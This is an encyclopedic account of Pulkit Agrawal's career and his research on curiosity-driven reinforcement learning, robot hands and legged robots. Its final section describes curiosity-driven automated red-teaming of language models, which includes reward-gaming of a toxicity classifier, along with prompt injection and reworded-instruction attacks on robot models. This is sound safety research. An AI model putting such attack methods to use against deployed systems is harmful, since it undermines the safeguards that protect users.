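# Pulkit Agrawal: career and research, from UC Berkeley to MIT's Improbable AI Lab

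## What did Agrawal study, and what did his doctoral research show?

Pulkit Agrawal is an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he directs the Improbable AI Lab. He also co-founded Eka Robotics. On his web page, Agrawal says he aims to build machines that can handle objects and move around much as people do. He calls this research "computational sensorimotor learning", in which machines learn perception and control together by acting.

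### Education

Agrawal earned his first degree, in electrical engineering, at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur and received its Director's Gold Medal, according to the MIT School of Engineering's profile *Pulkit Agrawal*. In a 2011 paper, he worked with Gahgene Gweon, Mikesh Udani, Bhiksha Raj and Carolyn Rosé on picking out the important parts of a group conversation directly from recorded speech. The paper won a best student paper award at that year's conference on Computer Supported Collaborative Learning.

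He then went to the University of California, Berkeley, for a master's degree and a PhD in computer science. A Fulbright Science and Technology award, a US scholarship for doctoral students from abroad, paid for part of his studies. His adviser was Jitendra Malik, who works on computer vision. In February 2018 Agrawal was still a PhD candidate and was giving job talks, including one that Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute advertised under the heading *Faculty Candidate*. He finished his thesis that year. According to *Department of EECS Announces 2024 Promotions*, he became an assistant professor in MIT's EECS department in July 2019.

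### From labelled photographs to self-motion

A few terms recur in all of his work. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable weights, which are tuned by training on examples. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error, in which the program, usually called the agent, learns to choose actions that earn more of a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions based on what it observes. In self-supervised learning, the training signal comes from the data itself, for instance from the effect of the agent's own actions, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

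Agrawal's first Berkeley papers were about recognising things in photographs. Of the things described above, they used only neural networks. Convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small learned filters, had just begun to displace hand-designed methods. Researchers usually pre-trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million hand-labelled photographs, then fine-tuned it by continuing to train it on the smaller dataset they cared about.

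Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, measured how much pre-training and fine-tuning contribute to object detection, where a program has to find the objects in a picture and name them. Ross Girshick had earlier helped to bring this two-step method to the task. A network that started from random weights and trained on about 13,000 labelled boxes scored 40.7 out of 100, while one that was pre-trained and then fine-tuned scored 54.1. When the team nearly tripled the number of boxes, to 37,000, the scores rose to 52.3 without pre-training and 59.2 with it. Pre-training still helped with more data, but by a smaller margin. The team also found no point at which longer pre-training on ImageNet stopped improving results on other datasets, although the gains diminished.

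They also looked in the network for "grandmother cells", an old idea from neuroscience of single units that respond to only one kind of thing. They found such units for only a few classes, including bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most classes, it took 30 to 40 of the 256 filters in the network's fifth layer to reach 90% of full performance. The strength of a filter's response hardly mattered, since replacing every response with a one or a zero lowered the image classification score from the network's top layers only from 74.1 to 73.7.

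All of this depended on labels people had supplied by hand. Animals learn to see without such labels, but they know how they have just moved. *Learning to See by Moving* (Agrawal, Carreira and Malik, 2015) used this self-motion, or egomotion, as the training signal. The roughly 20,500 training images came from a car driven through city streets with a camera and motion sensors. Two copies of one network each processed one of a pair of frames, which were at most seven frames apart. A smaller network on top used both outputs to predict how far the camera had moved forwards and sideways and how far it had turned. After training, the team discarded the smaller network and kept the rest as a general-purpose feature extractor.

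Training on motion worked about as well as training on the same number of labelled images. On a test with 397 kinds of scene and 20 labelled examples of each, fifth-layer features from the motion-trained network gave 12.4% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for the same design trained on 20,000 labelled ImageNet photographs. Training on a million labelled photographs raised accuracy to 33.3%, but no motion dataset of that size existed for comparison. The motion-trained network was better at matching the same part across different objects of one class than a network trained on 100,000 labelled images. It also beat the 20,000-image network at this task, but that result is weaker evidence because a network with random weights did too.

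### Learning by poking

Agrawal, Carreira and Malik had suggested, as one of the next steps, an agent that actively decides how to explore, unlike the car, whose route was not chosen for learning. A year later, Agrawal had a crude version running on a real robot. In *Learning to Poke by Poking*, Agrawal, Nair and colleagues (2016) put a Baxter robot in front of a table with one to three objects on it. The robot picked a random point on an object and poked it with its finger, using a random direction and length. It could run day and night without supervision. In more than 400 hours, it made over 100,000 pokes on 16 objects, and each poke produced images from before and after and a record of the action. Agrawal and Ashvin Nair contributed equally, and their co-authors were Malik, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine.

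From these records the team trained two models together. A forward model takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. An inverse model takes the states before and after and infers the action. Predicting every pixel of the next picture is very hard and mostly beside the point: it matters more that a glass jar will break than where each shard lands. So the forward model predicts a compact numerical description of the picture, its features. But training that is free to choose the features has an easy way to cheat, which is to set them all to zero, since the prediction is then always right. The inverse model rules this out, because two identical blanks carry no trace of the poke. The combined loss, the quantity that training reduces, was

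L = L(inverse) + 0.1 · L(forward).

To test the result, the team showed the robot a picture of the goal. The robot chose a poke, looked again, and chose another, up to a maximum of ten. It moved objects, including a red cup unlike anything in the training set, much farther than any single poke in training had. It failed to push objects around an obstacle because it planned only one poke ahead.

The comparisons gave mixed results. A simple hand-built program that located the object and pushed it towards the target did about as well as the joint model over long distances. The learned models were better at getting an object's orientation right, though Agrawal and his colleagues were not satisfied with their performance there either. In a separate simulation, the forward model helped with 10,000 or 20,000 training examples but made no difference with 100,000. The paper's lasting contribution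 was probably to pair the two models, an approach that Agrawal and others at Berkeley soon used for another purpose.

### The curiosity reward

Random poking is an inefficient way to experiment. Most random pokes would have gone through empty air, so the team needed a depth camera to aim at objects. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning, where an agent that explores at random and gets a reward only at the goal may never reach it, and so never learn anything. People manage with very few outside rewards because, as Agrawal told Quanta Magazine (2017), "You make your own rewards, right?"

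Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built an agent that does this. Deepak Pathak, a researcher in Trevor Darrell's lab at Berkeley, was the lead author, and Darrell and Alexei Efros were the other two. Their intrinsic reward, or curiosity, is a reward the agent gives itself for meeting something it could not predict. One step goes like this:

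1. The agent is in state s, takes action a and arrives in state s′. A state here is the current video frame together with the three before it.
2. A network turns both states into features, φ(s) and φ(s′), each a list of 288 numbers.
3. The inverse model guesses the action from φ(s) and φ(s′). Its mistakes train the features, which therefore come to hold whatever helps to identify the agent's actions.
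4. The forward model predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and the action.
5. The agent receives the reward (η/2) · ‖predicted features − actual features‖², where η is a scaling factor.
6. Training adjusts the policy to earn more of this reward, plus any reward from the task itself. At the same time it adjusts the forward model to make the prediction error smaller.

Suppose there are only two features and η = 1. The forward model predicts (0.2, 0.5) and the actual features are (0.6, 0.2). The differences are 0.4 and 0.3, their squares add up to 0.25, and half of that is a reward of 0.125. After several visits, the improved forward model predicts (0.55, 0.25). If the actual features are still (0.6, 0.2), both differences are 0.05 and the reward is 0.0025, a fiftieth of what it was, so the agent moves on.

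The features distinguish this curiosity reward from earlier ones, several of which used raw observations. Leaves moving in a breeze are nearly impossible to predict pixel by pixel, so an agent with a pixel-based reward could watch them forever. The leaves don't help the inverse model infer what the agent did, so in principle the features exclude them and they don't affect the reward.

The main test was a 3D maze in VizDoom, a research version of the game Doom, with nine rooms and a single reward for finding a vest. When started 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, the curious agent averaged a final score of 100%, while the same learning algorithm without curiosity scored 0%. A rival exploration method, VIME, scored 46.1%, but that figure came from another group's paper and used a different underlying algorithm. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66% of runs, or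 two of three, while agents with pixel-based curiosity or none never did. When the team replaced 40% of the image with white noise in the 270-step version, the curious agent still got a perfect score, but the pixel-based agent did much worse.

In Super Mario Bros., the agent got no reward from the game, but it still crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest this is because dying early means seeing the same small, predictable part of the game again. The agent got stuck at a pit 38% of the way through the level, which takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. Because it never got across, it received no sign that there was anything on the other side.

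Some of what the agent learned carried over to other levels. After training on the first level and then the second, it got farther in the second than an agent trained only there for the same number of steps. On the third level, more training reduced its average distance from 319 to 98. The agent could not get past one spot and already knew everything before it, so it received almost no reward and its policy got worse. The team compared this to boredom.

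Agrawal's thesis, *Computational Sensorimotor Learning* (2018), connects this work to the evolution of intelligence. He writes that evolution took roughly 3.5 billion years to produce an ape's sensorimotor skills, but only about 18 million more to produce people who reason and talk. He infers that sensorimotor skills probably laid the groundwork for reasoning and language. Infants seem to follow a similar order, since one prominent theory holds that their play is a series of experiments on how things behave. His case studies were the game-playing agent and robots that learned to push objects, handle ropes and find their way around offices. He presents the evolutionary argument tentatively, as an analogy. The time evolution took to produce a skill is weak evidence of how hard that skill is to engineer, or of which skills must come first.

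### Noise and distraction

The best-known objection to this kind of curiosity is the "noisy TV" problem. If what happens next is truly random, even a perfect forward model keeps making errors, so the agent keeps earning reward and stays where the randomness is. Burda, Edwards and colleagues, including Pathak, Darrell and Efros but not Agrawal, tested this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents reached the goal consistently after a long enough run.

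The 2017 white-noise test did not reveal this problem because the agent had no influence over the noise. In the maze, the agent changes the channel itself. To recognise the action "change channel" from two frames, the inverse model needs features that represent the screen, so the forward model has to predict a random picture. The 2017 method therefore filters out noise that the agent cannot influence but remains vulnerable to noise that the agent can switch on.

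The same study was the widest test of curiosity up to then, covering 54 environments with no outside reward. It also removed the end-of-episode signal, which can reveal information about the real goal and which earlier reward-free experiments had left in. Agents with inverse-model features still scored more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. A Mario agent driven only by curiosity discovered 11 levels when trained with much more computing and features from a fixed random network.

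The results with random features complicate the 2017 account. Burda and colleagues found that agents using them beat random play in 70% of the Atari games, nearly as many as with learned features. For many video games, the inverse model that had seemed essential in 2017 was only slightly better than no feature learning at all. Learned features did transfer better to a Mario level with a different colour scheme, though the evidence came from only two pairs of levels.

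Even without noise, a curious agent may explore new things instead of scoring in a game where points are easy to find. Researchers usually add the curiosity reward to the task reward with a fixed weight λ, and the policy that is best for the sum may not be best for the task. A 2019 benchmark study by Adrien Ali Taïga and others had found that such bonuses did not consistently beat simple random exploration across Atari games.

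Agrawal's group at MIT took this up. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, proposed a method called Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), which lets the agent be curious on one condition: it must earn as much task reward as the best policy trained on task reward alone. Nobody knows that best score in advance. EIPO therefore trains a second, task-only policy alongside the curious one and uses it as the yardstick. The curious policy learns from

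(1 + α) · task reward + curiosity reward,

and α changes during training. When the curious policy falls behind the task-only policy on task reward, α goes up and the task counts for more. When it is ahead, α comes down and curiosity gets more room. In a small test maze, α fell while the agent was still searching for the goal and rose once the agent had found it.

The team ran EIPO on 61 Atari games, mainly with random network distillation, a newer curiosity reward that measures how badly a trained network imitates a fixed random one. The estimated probability of beating training on the game score alone was 0.49 for plain curiosity and 0.65 for EIPO (95% interval 0.62 to 0.67), where 0.5 means no consistent advantage. EIPO also beat a version that turned curiosity down on a fixed schedule. It helped mostly by removing the damage curiosity did on the easy games. On the games where curiosity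 helps most, EIPO's average was only slightly above that of ordinary curiosity, and the difference was well within the margin of error.

The gains were less consistent with the 2017 curiosity reward than with the newer one. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the older reward was weaker or whether EIPO's settings needed adjusting for it. According to the paper, Agrawal conceived and oversaw the project, Zhang-Wei Hong came up with the constraint and built the first prototype, Eric Chen developed the earlier heuristics that led to it and ran the experiments at scale, and Joni Pajarinen of Aalto University checked the formulation.

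Research on exploration has since moved away from using prediction error as the only source of curiosity. In 2024, Agrawal's lab published Random Latent Exploration, a method in which the agent pursues randomly sampled goals. Other researchers have used programs to search for the curiosity reward. MIT News reported that one such system, from another MIT team, generated 52,000 exploration algorithms, and that the best two were entirely new.

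*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) examines intrinsic rewards found by a search of this general kind. The agent has four "needs", for viewing, picking up, dropping and toggling things. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that can grow over time and falls when the matching event happens. The reward is the drop in a weighted sum of their squares. The total reward over an episode has a fixed ceiling, so a random television could not provide unlimited reward. The weakness is that an agent could find a way to reset its needs to zero. With four weights of 1 and every need starting at 0.5, the ceiling is 4 × 0.25 = 1, and such an agent would collect all of it in the first step.

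## What has the Improbable AI Lab done in robotics?

After joining MIT in July 2019, Agrawal set up a group in its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). He says he calls it the Improbable AI Lab because its members work on general artificial intelligence, which he describes as "unconceivable/unthinkable, but not impossible in our lifetime". Its robotics projects have had narrower goals, such as getting robots to turn an object over in their fingers, run on grass and screw a leg onto a table.

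### Teaching and members

Agrawal developed two MIT classes on his research programme, "Sensorimotor Learning" and "Advanced Sensorimotor Learning", according to MIT EECS. He has also taught robot manipulation and graduate machine learning, and in summer 2024 he taught short courses on reinforcement learning and robotics for people in industry.

Two students, Tao Chen and Gabriel Margolis, led most of the work described below. Chen (not the Eric Chen of the curiosity work) built the systems for robot hands and finished his PhD in 2024. Margolis works mainly on legged robots. Anthony Simeonov, now at Boston Dynamics, used a few demonstrations to teach robots to rearrange objects, and also worked on furniture assembly. Anurag Ajay, now at Google, planned an agent's actions with generative models, the kind of program that produces images. Abhishek Gupta, a postdoc who now teaches at the University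 of Washington, worked on training robots with feedback from non-experts and in simulated copies of real rooms.

Edward Adelson, a senior colleague at MIT, has co-authored papers on several of the lab's robot hands and touch-sensing systems. Another senior colleague, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, worked with Simeonov on rearranging objects and with Ajay on planning.

### Training in a simulator

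Physical robots gather experience slowly, as the poking robot at Berkeley did. Simulators are much faster. A single graphics card simulated 92 days of practice for one of the lab's running robots in under three hours. The drawback is the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator runs on a physical robot. The gap exists because simulators only approximate friction and contact, real motors respond with a delay, and real cameras are noisy.

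Much of the lab's work on hands and legs follows the same recipe:

1. A "teacher" policy learns by RL in the simulator. It receives information that a real robot could not easily measure, such as an object's exact velocity or the friction of the ground.
2. A "student" policy learns to copy the teacher's actions using only what the real robot's sensors will provide, such as joint angles and camera images.
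3. During training, the team varies masses, friction, motor strength and other properties at random, so that the policies cannot depend on one version of the physics. Roboticists call this domain randomisation.
4. The team runs the student on the robot without further training.

Splitting the training in two makes it easier. A policy that learns from a camera by trial and error has to work out what it is looking at and what to do at the same time. A student policy trained with a teacher has a correct action to copy in every situation. Other groups had used this method for self-driving cars and walking robots before the lab did.

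### Turning objects in the hand

The lab tried this approach on in-hand reorientation, turning an object to a new orientation with the fingers. People do this when they pick up a screwdriver and point it at the screw. The task is hard for robots because the fingers keep making and breaking contact with the object. Most earlier systems could handle only one object or a few simple shapes.

In *A System for General In-Hand Object Re-Orientation*, Chen, Xu and Agrawal (2021) trained policies on more than 2,000 objects, entirely in simulation. They used a simulated Shadow Hand, which has five fingers and 24 joints. The EGAD object set had 2,282 varied shapes, and the YCB set had 78 scans of everyday things such as mugs and forks. A trial succeeded if the object came within 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, of the target orientation.

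With the palm facing up, the teacher succeeded in 96% of trials on the EGAD shapes and 80% on the everyday objects. The student did about as well, with 92% and 81%, although it received no velocities. It still received the object's exact position and remaining rotation, which a real robot would have to estimate.

With the palm facing down and no table underneath, the same training produced a 0% success rate because the object fell. The team then trained a separate policy to lift objects off a table, and started each trial from a grasp that policy had found. For the everyday objects, they also began training with gravity pointing slightly upwards and shifted it to normal in steps. The student succeeded in 67% of trials on everyday objects, compared with 45% without the gradual change in gravity. On the EGAD shapes, it reached 74% without that change.

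None of these policies received information about the object's shape. The team had expected shape recognition to be the main research problem and was surprised that the policies worked this well without it. With the palm up, the policy learned to toss the object with a spin and catch it at the right moment, which works for many shapes but badly for knives and forks. Chen and colleagues reviewed 100 failed trials with everyday objects and found that 60% involved long, small or thin ones.

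Policies that used simulated cameras had more trouble. The team trained a separate policy for each of six objects and used a looser standard for success. Success rates ranged from 50% for a Lego Duplo piece to 90% for a mug. The team also checked that the tosses needed only realistic forces, but had no results from a real hand.

Chen, Tippur and colleagues (2022) reported those results in *Visual Dexterity*, which *Science Robotics* published in 2023. They used the D'Claw, an open-source hand with three fingers, and a version with a fourth finger added. The setup cost less than $5,000, while a Shadow Hand costs more than $100,000. The robot had sensors for its joint angles and one depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. A single policy trained on 150 objects used these readings to set new finger positions 12 times a second. The team specified the goal as a set of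 3D points showing how the object should end up.

They narrowed the sim-to-real gap in several ways:

- They used depth images and left out colour, because simulated depth looks more like the real thing.
- They ran many simulated hands with different joint properties and kept the settings that best matched the real hand's movements.
- They pushed the simulated object around with random forces.
- They gave the real fingers soft tips, which grip better and tolerate small errors.

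Training the student on realistic camera views took more than 20 days. The team cut this to about four days by training it first on complete sets of points, then on views in which the fingers hid part of the object.

For the measurements, they 3D-printed seven of the training shapes and five new ones and tested each 20 times. With three soft-tipped fingers and a table under the object, the success rates were:

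| | Real hand, within 23° | Simulation, within 23° | Real hand, within 46° | Simulation, within 46° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training shapes | 79% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| New shapes | 55% | 85% | 86% | 87% |

The real hand was nearly as good as the simulated one at turning an object to roughly the right orientation, but it was much less precise, especially with new shapes. Even the stricter limit here allows about four times as much error as the one in the 2021 work, so the success rates from the two papers are not comparable.

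Turning objects in the air took four fingers and was far less reliable. The hand dropped a toy truck from the training set in 23% of trials and a new duck-shaped object in 56%. When it kept hold of the duck, it got within 23 degrees of the target 75% of the time, so about one in three attempts succeeded overall. In simulation, it dropped the duck about 20% of the time. Chen and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from the simulator's approximations and how much from the real duck being harder to hold.

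The system's median time was under seven seconds. Another group's hand had taken more than 70 seconds to turn a duck, though that hand was more precise and turned the duck about only two axes.

Chen and his colleagues suspected that the hand dropped things partly because it had no sense of touch. The lab has since built the EyeSight Hand (2024), which has touch sensors all over it. Chen also went on to build a system that peels vegetables with a robot hand.

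### Running and walking

In *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning*, Margolis, Yang and colleagues (2022) applied the recipe to the MIT Mini Cheetah, a four-legged robot that weighs 9 kg and stands 30 cm tall. The robot had joint sensors and a tilt sensor but no camera. The teacher received 12 numbers describing conditions such as ground friction and motor strength, and a small network compressed them into eight numbers, z. The student made an estimate, ẑ, of z from the last 15 sets of sensor readings, and training reduced the error (ẑ − z)². A slipping foot changes the joint readings, so the student can adapt to ice without measuring friction directly.

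Training failed when it included high speeds from the start. The simulated robot almost never ran fast by chance, so it earned almost no reward. The team therefore arranged all the commands in a grid by speed and turning rate, and began training with the slow ones. Whenever the robot did well on one command, the program added the neighbouring commands to the training.

The grid matters because a fast robot can't also turn sharply. Friction has to supply the sideways acceleration, which equals speed times turning rate, so

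v · ω ≤ μ · g,

where v is the speed, ω the turning rate, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. If μ is 0.6, a robot moving at 1 m/s can turn at up to 5.9 radians per second, but at 4 m/s it can manage only 1.5. Raising the limits on speed and turning separately would produce many commands that no robot could follow.

The real robot sustained 3.9 m/s indoors, above the previous record of 3.7 m/s, which a conventional controller had set on the same machine. Another team using RL reached 3.9 m/s at about the same time. Outdoors, the robot ran 10 metres over uneven grass in 2.94 seconds, or 3.4 m/s. It also spun on ice and climbed loose pebbles, but those tests were demonstrations without success rates.

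The robot still ran much slower in reality than in simulation. When commanded to run at 6 m/s, it ran at 5.46 m/s in simulation and averaged 3.81 m/s in reality. With a policy that did not estimate the conditions, it ran at 5.07 m/s in simulation and 2.49 m/s in reality, so the estimate helped much more on the real robot.

Other robots have since gone much faster. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, ran a 36.5 kg robot at 13.2 m/s on a treadmill and 11.65 m/s outdoors, which they believe is a record for four-legged robots. The two robots differ too much to compare their training methods by speed. Tao and colleagues also trained with a grid of commands, but put much of their effort into simulating how motors lose torque near top speed. Margolis and colleagues had suggested overestimated motor strength as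 one possible cause of their own gap.

Even a well-trained policy can fail on terrain that was missing from its simulation, and the usual remedy is to change the training setup and retrain. In *Walk These Ways*, Margolis and Agrawal (2022) instead trained one policy that could walk in many styles, so that a person could adjust the style by remote control while the robot was moving. Eight numbers set the style: three for the timing of the feet, and one each for step frequency, body height, body tilt, stance width and how high the feet swing.

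All the training was on flat ground. With the right settings, a real Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, climbed stairs, pushed through thick bushes and crawled under a bar 22 cm off the ground.

With adjustable gaits, the trotting robot stayed up for 88% of the maximum time on simulated platforms up to 16 cm high, only slightly longer than the 83% for a policy without them. The adjustable policy was worse at sprinting on flat ground, and a person still had to choose its settings.

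### The work of designing environments

These robots learned their own movements, but people did a lot of work to make this possible. The reward in *Visual Dexterity*, for example, had five terms for turning objects on a table and two more for turning them in the air. One term penalised the robot when its fingertips were far from the object. Without it, the fingers hardly touched the object during training.

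*Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (Park, Margolis and Agrawal, 2024) argues that environment shaping is the main bottleneck in using reinforcement learning (RL) for robots. Environment shaping includes deciding what the policy observes, what its outputs control, what earns a reward, and how each trial starts and ends. Many papers describe the finished environment but give no procedure for designing one for a new robot or task. Standard benchmarks also come with the shaping already done, so good scores on them don't show that an algorithm would work without it.

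The lab describes environment shaping as a search inside a search. A shaping function f turns a plain environment E into a training environment f(E). The inner search, ordinary RL, finds the policy π that performs best in f(E). The outer search looks for the f whose policy performs best on unshaped test versions of the task. Engineers now do the outer search by hand. They train a policy, watch what it does, change f and try again.

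The team measured how much shaping matters by removing one piece at a time from three standard tasks. A simulated humanoid scored 7,554 with all the shaping and 0 when its policy received the simulator's raw data. A robot hand scored 38,777 with all the shaping and 0 when it was rewarded only for completing the task. Some of the shaping lowered performance, since the hand's score rose to 141,155 when it trained on a single goal instead of many.

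They also tried to automate the work with Eureka, an existing method in which a language model writes reward code and improves it over several rounds. They tested it with GPT-4 on a task for a four-legged robot. With everything else already in place, Eureka designed any one of the reward, the observations or the actions about as well as people had. When it had to design the reward and the observations together, its score fell to 0.196, compared with 0.973 for the human design. When it had to design all three, GPT-4 failed to produce working code.

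Models newer than GPT-4 might do better, but Park and colleagues found a difficulty that does not depend on the model. They started from unshaped environments and replaced one component at a time with the human-designed version, keeping whichever change helped most. The search often got stuck where no single change improved the result, although changing several at once would have.

Researchers can instead train policies on recordings of people operating robots remotely. Park and colleagues object that the human work required grows in proportion to the amount of data, and that policies trained on a small set of recordings are not robust.

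### Learning from people

The lab also studies imitation learning, in which a policy is trained to copy recorded human demonstrations. *From Imitation to Refinement* (Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues, 2024), presented at a robotics conference in 2025, tested the limits of this method on assembly tasks. In one task, a simulated arm had to pick up a table leg, insert it and screw it in. The success rate levelled off at about 80%, even with 100,000 demonstrations.

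They suggest two causes. Small errors lead the robot into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. The policy also plans in chunks, carrying out eight actions, or nearly a second of movement, before it uses new observations. If the leg slips on its way into the hole, the robot can't react until the next chunk.

Their method, ResiP, leaves the imitation policy unchanged and adds a small second policy, trained by RL, that adjusts every action:

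action = planned action + correction.

The corrections start close to zero, and in most of the tasks the robot makes them ten times a second. The only reward is a 1 when two parts fit together. This sparse reward can work because the imitation policy already succeeds some of the time, so the demonstrations partly replace the hand-designed rewards used elsewhere.

Starting from 50 demonstrations, ResiP raised the success rate from 54% to 98% on the table-leg task, from 7% to 97% on the lamp task, and from 5% to 99% on fitting a peg into a hole. On the three furniture tasks, success fell to between 70% and 77% when the parts started up to 5 cm from their usual places instead of up to 1.5 cm.

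All these figures come from simulation, where the correcting policy receives the exact positions of the parts. For a real arm, the team had to train another policy, which used cameras, on about 400 simulated runs and 10 to 40 real demonstrations.

Researchers are still developing this approach. *Improving Imitation Policies for Multi-Phase Tasks through Residual Learning Allocation* (2026) cites the assembly paper and later work on learned corrections, including a 2025 paper by Ankile with different co-authors and a 2026 paper on correcting vision-language-action models, which choose a robot's actions from camera images and written instructions.

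DEXOP (2025) is a hand exoskeleton designed to make demonstrations easier to collect. Hao-Shu Fang and Branden Romero, both postdocs in the lab, built it with Adelson, Agrawal and others. Agrawal describes it as passive (it has no motors) and force-transparent (the wearer can feel the forces of contact). He says it makes data collection faster and the data better. Each demonstration may be easier to collect, but a person still has to perform it, so the problem that Park and colleagues raised remains.

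The newest robotics papers on Agrawal's web page also date from 2025. One of them, SoftMimic, presents a method for training humanoid robots to give way when pushed, with a stiffness the user can set. The page's only paper from 2026 is about language models.

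## How has his group worked on language models, and what has he said about AI safety?

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Agrawal's group has looked for inputs that make such models misbehave, and for ways to teach them new things without damaging what they already do well. Three students led most of this work. Zhang-Wei Hong, who had also worked on EIPO, finished his PhD in 2025 and is now at IBM. Agrawal lists the other two, Idan Shenfeld and Jyothish Pari, as current members of the lab.

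### A curious tester

Before releasing a chatbot, companies usually hire people to search for prompts that make it give bad answers, so that the faults can be fixed. This is called red-teaming. People are slow and miss things, so in 2022 Ethan Perez and others used RL to train one language model to test another. The tester writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a separate program called a classifier scores the reply for toxicity (hateful or abusive content). That score is the tester's reward.

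In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) set out to fix a weakness in this method. Once the tester finds a few prompts that work, RL makes it more likely to write them again, because repeating one earns as much reward as discovering another, and trying something new may earn no reward. The tester ends up writing almost the same prompt over and over, and the developer never learns about the other faults.

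The team changed the reward so that repetition pays less. They added four things:

- **Novelty in wording.** The tester earns more when a prompt shares fewer words and phrases with the prompts it has already written.
- **Novelty in meaning.** Another model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The tester earns more when the list differs from earlier ones.
- **An entropy bonus.** This rewards the tester for choosing its words more randomly.
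- **A natural-language bonus.** This penalises gibberish, which can fool the classifier into giving a high score. The team used it in the tests on chatbots.

Suppose an old prompt scores 0.9 for toxicity and has a similarity of 0.95 to earlier prompts, while a new one scores 0.7 and has a similarity of 0.2. Without a novelty reward, the old prompt earns a higher reward. Subtracting similarity from toxicity gives the old prompt −0.05 and the new one 0.5. Like the 2017 curiosity reward, the novelty reward shrinks with repetition, but it is based on similarity to past prompts rather than prediction error.

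The tester was GPT-2, which has only 137 million weights. The team compared it with a tester trained by ordinary RL, another that was also rewarded for drawing varied replies from the target, and two that used written instructions without RL. In the first test, the tester had to add a few words to the opening of a film review so that the target would continue it with something toxic. The curious tester was about as successful as the other RL testers, and its prompts were much more varied. Against two models trained to follow instructions, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, it was more successful and its prompts were more varied.

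Simpler fixes did not work as well. Sampling the tester's words more randomly increased variety, but by much less. Keeping the tester closer to the original GPT-2 also increased variety, but made the prompts less effective. The entropy bonus alone had little effect. The novelty rewards compare each prompt with all the earlier ones, which random sampling does not do.

### What the 196 prompts show

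The result that drew most attention came from LLaMA2-7b-chat, which Meta had fine-tuned with human feedback to avoid toxic replies. The model had given no toxic replies to an existing set of test prompts, but the curious tester found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier scored as toxic.

That number depends heavily on the classifier. The four successful prompts printed in the paper's main text are all harmless questions that received polite but confused refusals. One reply said that college football is not a real activity, and the classifier gave it a 51% probability of being toxic. Another, which the classifier put at 85%, said that children cannot support their parents. These replies are wrong, and a few might cause offence, but most people would not call them toxic, so the tester had partly learned to find the classifier's mistakes.

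The comparison with people is also weak. MIT CSAIL reported in April 2024 that the technique "outperformed human testers". That claim rests on a pilot study in which 16 people, drawn from the authors and their colleagues, each spent five minutes with LLaMA2. They wrote 100 prompts in total, and the classifier rated none of the replies above 50%. In the earlier chatbot tests, the automated tester had written about 40,000 prompts. If it wrote as many here, about one in 200 succeeded, so 100 of its prompts would be expected to produce at most one success. The study does show that a machine can try far more prompts than people can.

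Hong and colleagues also warn that someone has to set the weight of the novelty rewards, and that the best weight may depend on the model or task. They suggest EIPO as a possible remedy.

Researchers are still trying to stop automated testers from repeating the same attacks. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that RL made an 8-billion-weight tester more successful but did not automatically make its attacks more varied. A diversity reward sometimes improved both, but it made training unstable, and some runs produced very poor testers. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained by self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. Its attacks include prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a model's input to hijack the model. Diverse attacks are an explicit goal because they could let developers train a model's defences against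 one attacker instead of many specialised ones.

Two related papers from November 2026 study how attackers lose variety when they adapt to their target. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* cites the curiosity method as one of several that reward diversity directly. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* reports that updating the defender during training delayed the loss of variety, but the different versions of the experiment had converged by the 24th round.

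### Robots and reworded instructions

Later in 2024, the lab applied red-teaming to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, wanted to know whether robots that do well on standard tests can still do the same tasks when someone words the request differently. Their method works as follows:

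1. GPT-4o, a model that can process images, receives a picture of the robot's surroundings and a short task name, such as "open drawer".
2. It writes five sets of instructions for the task, and the program keeps the most varied set.
3. A simulated robot tries to follow them.
4. The instructions that failed go back to GPT-4o as examples, and it writes more like them.

The robots did much worse on the new instructions:

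| Robot model | Test | Original instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Diffuser | CALVIN, 27 tasks | about 90% | 53% |
| 3D-Diffuser | RLBench, 18 tasks | 79% | 3% |
| OpenVLA | Picking up a drink can | 76% | 31% |

Just rephrasing the original instructions with GPT-4o reduced success on CALVIN to 67%. Instructions written to defeat 3D-Diffuser also often defeated GR-1, which was trained differently. The team suspects that 3D-Diffuser did so badly on RLBench because its instructions come from templates and are all very similar. Size alone did not solve the problem, since OpenVLA is about 35 times the size of the other two models.

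3D-Diffuser could open a drawer when told to "open the drawer", but never when told to grip the handle gently and pull it "towards yourself". Extra steps, adverbs and unusual words also caused trouble. Some failures, however, were due to instructions that didn't match the task. For the task of pushing something into a drawer, one of the lowest-scoring instructions was to find the drawer and open it fully, so a robot that did exactly that would have failed the test.

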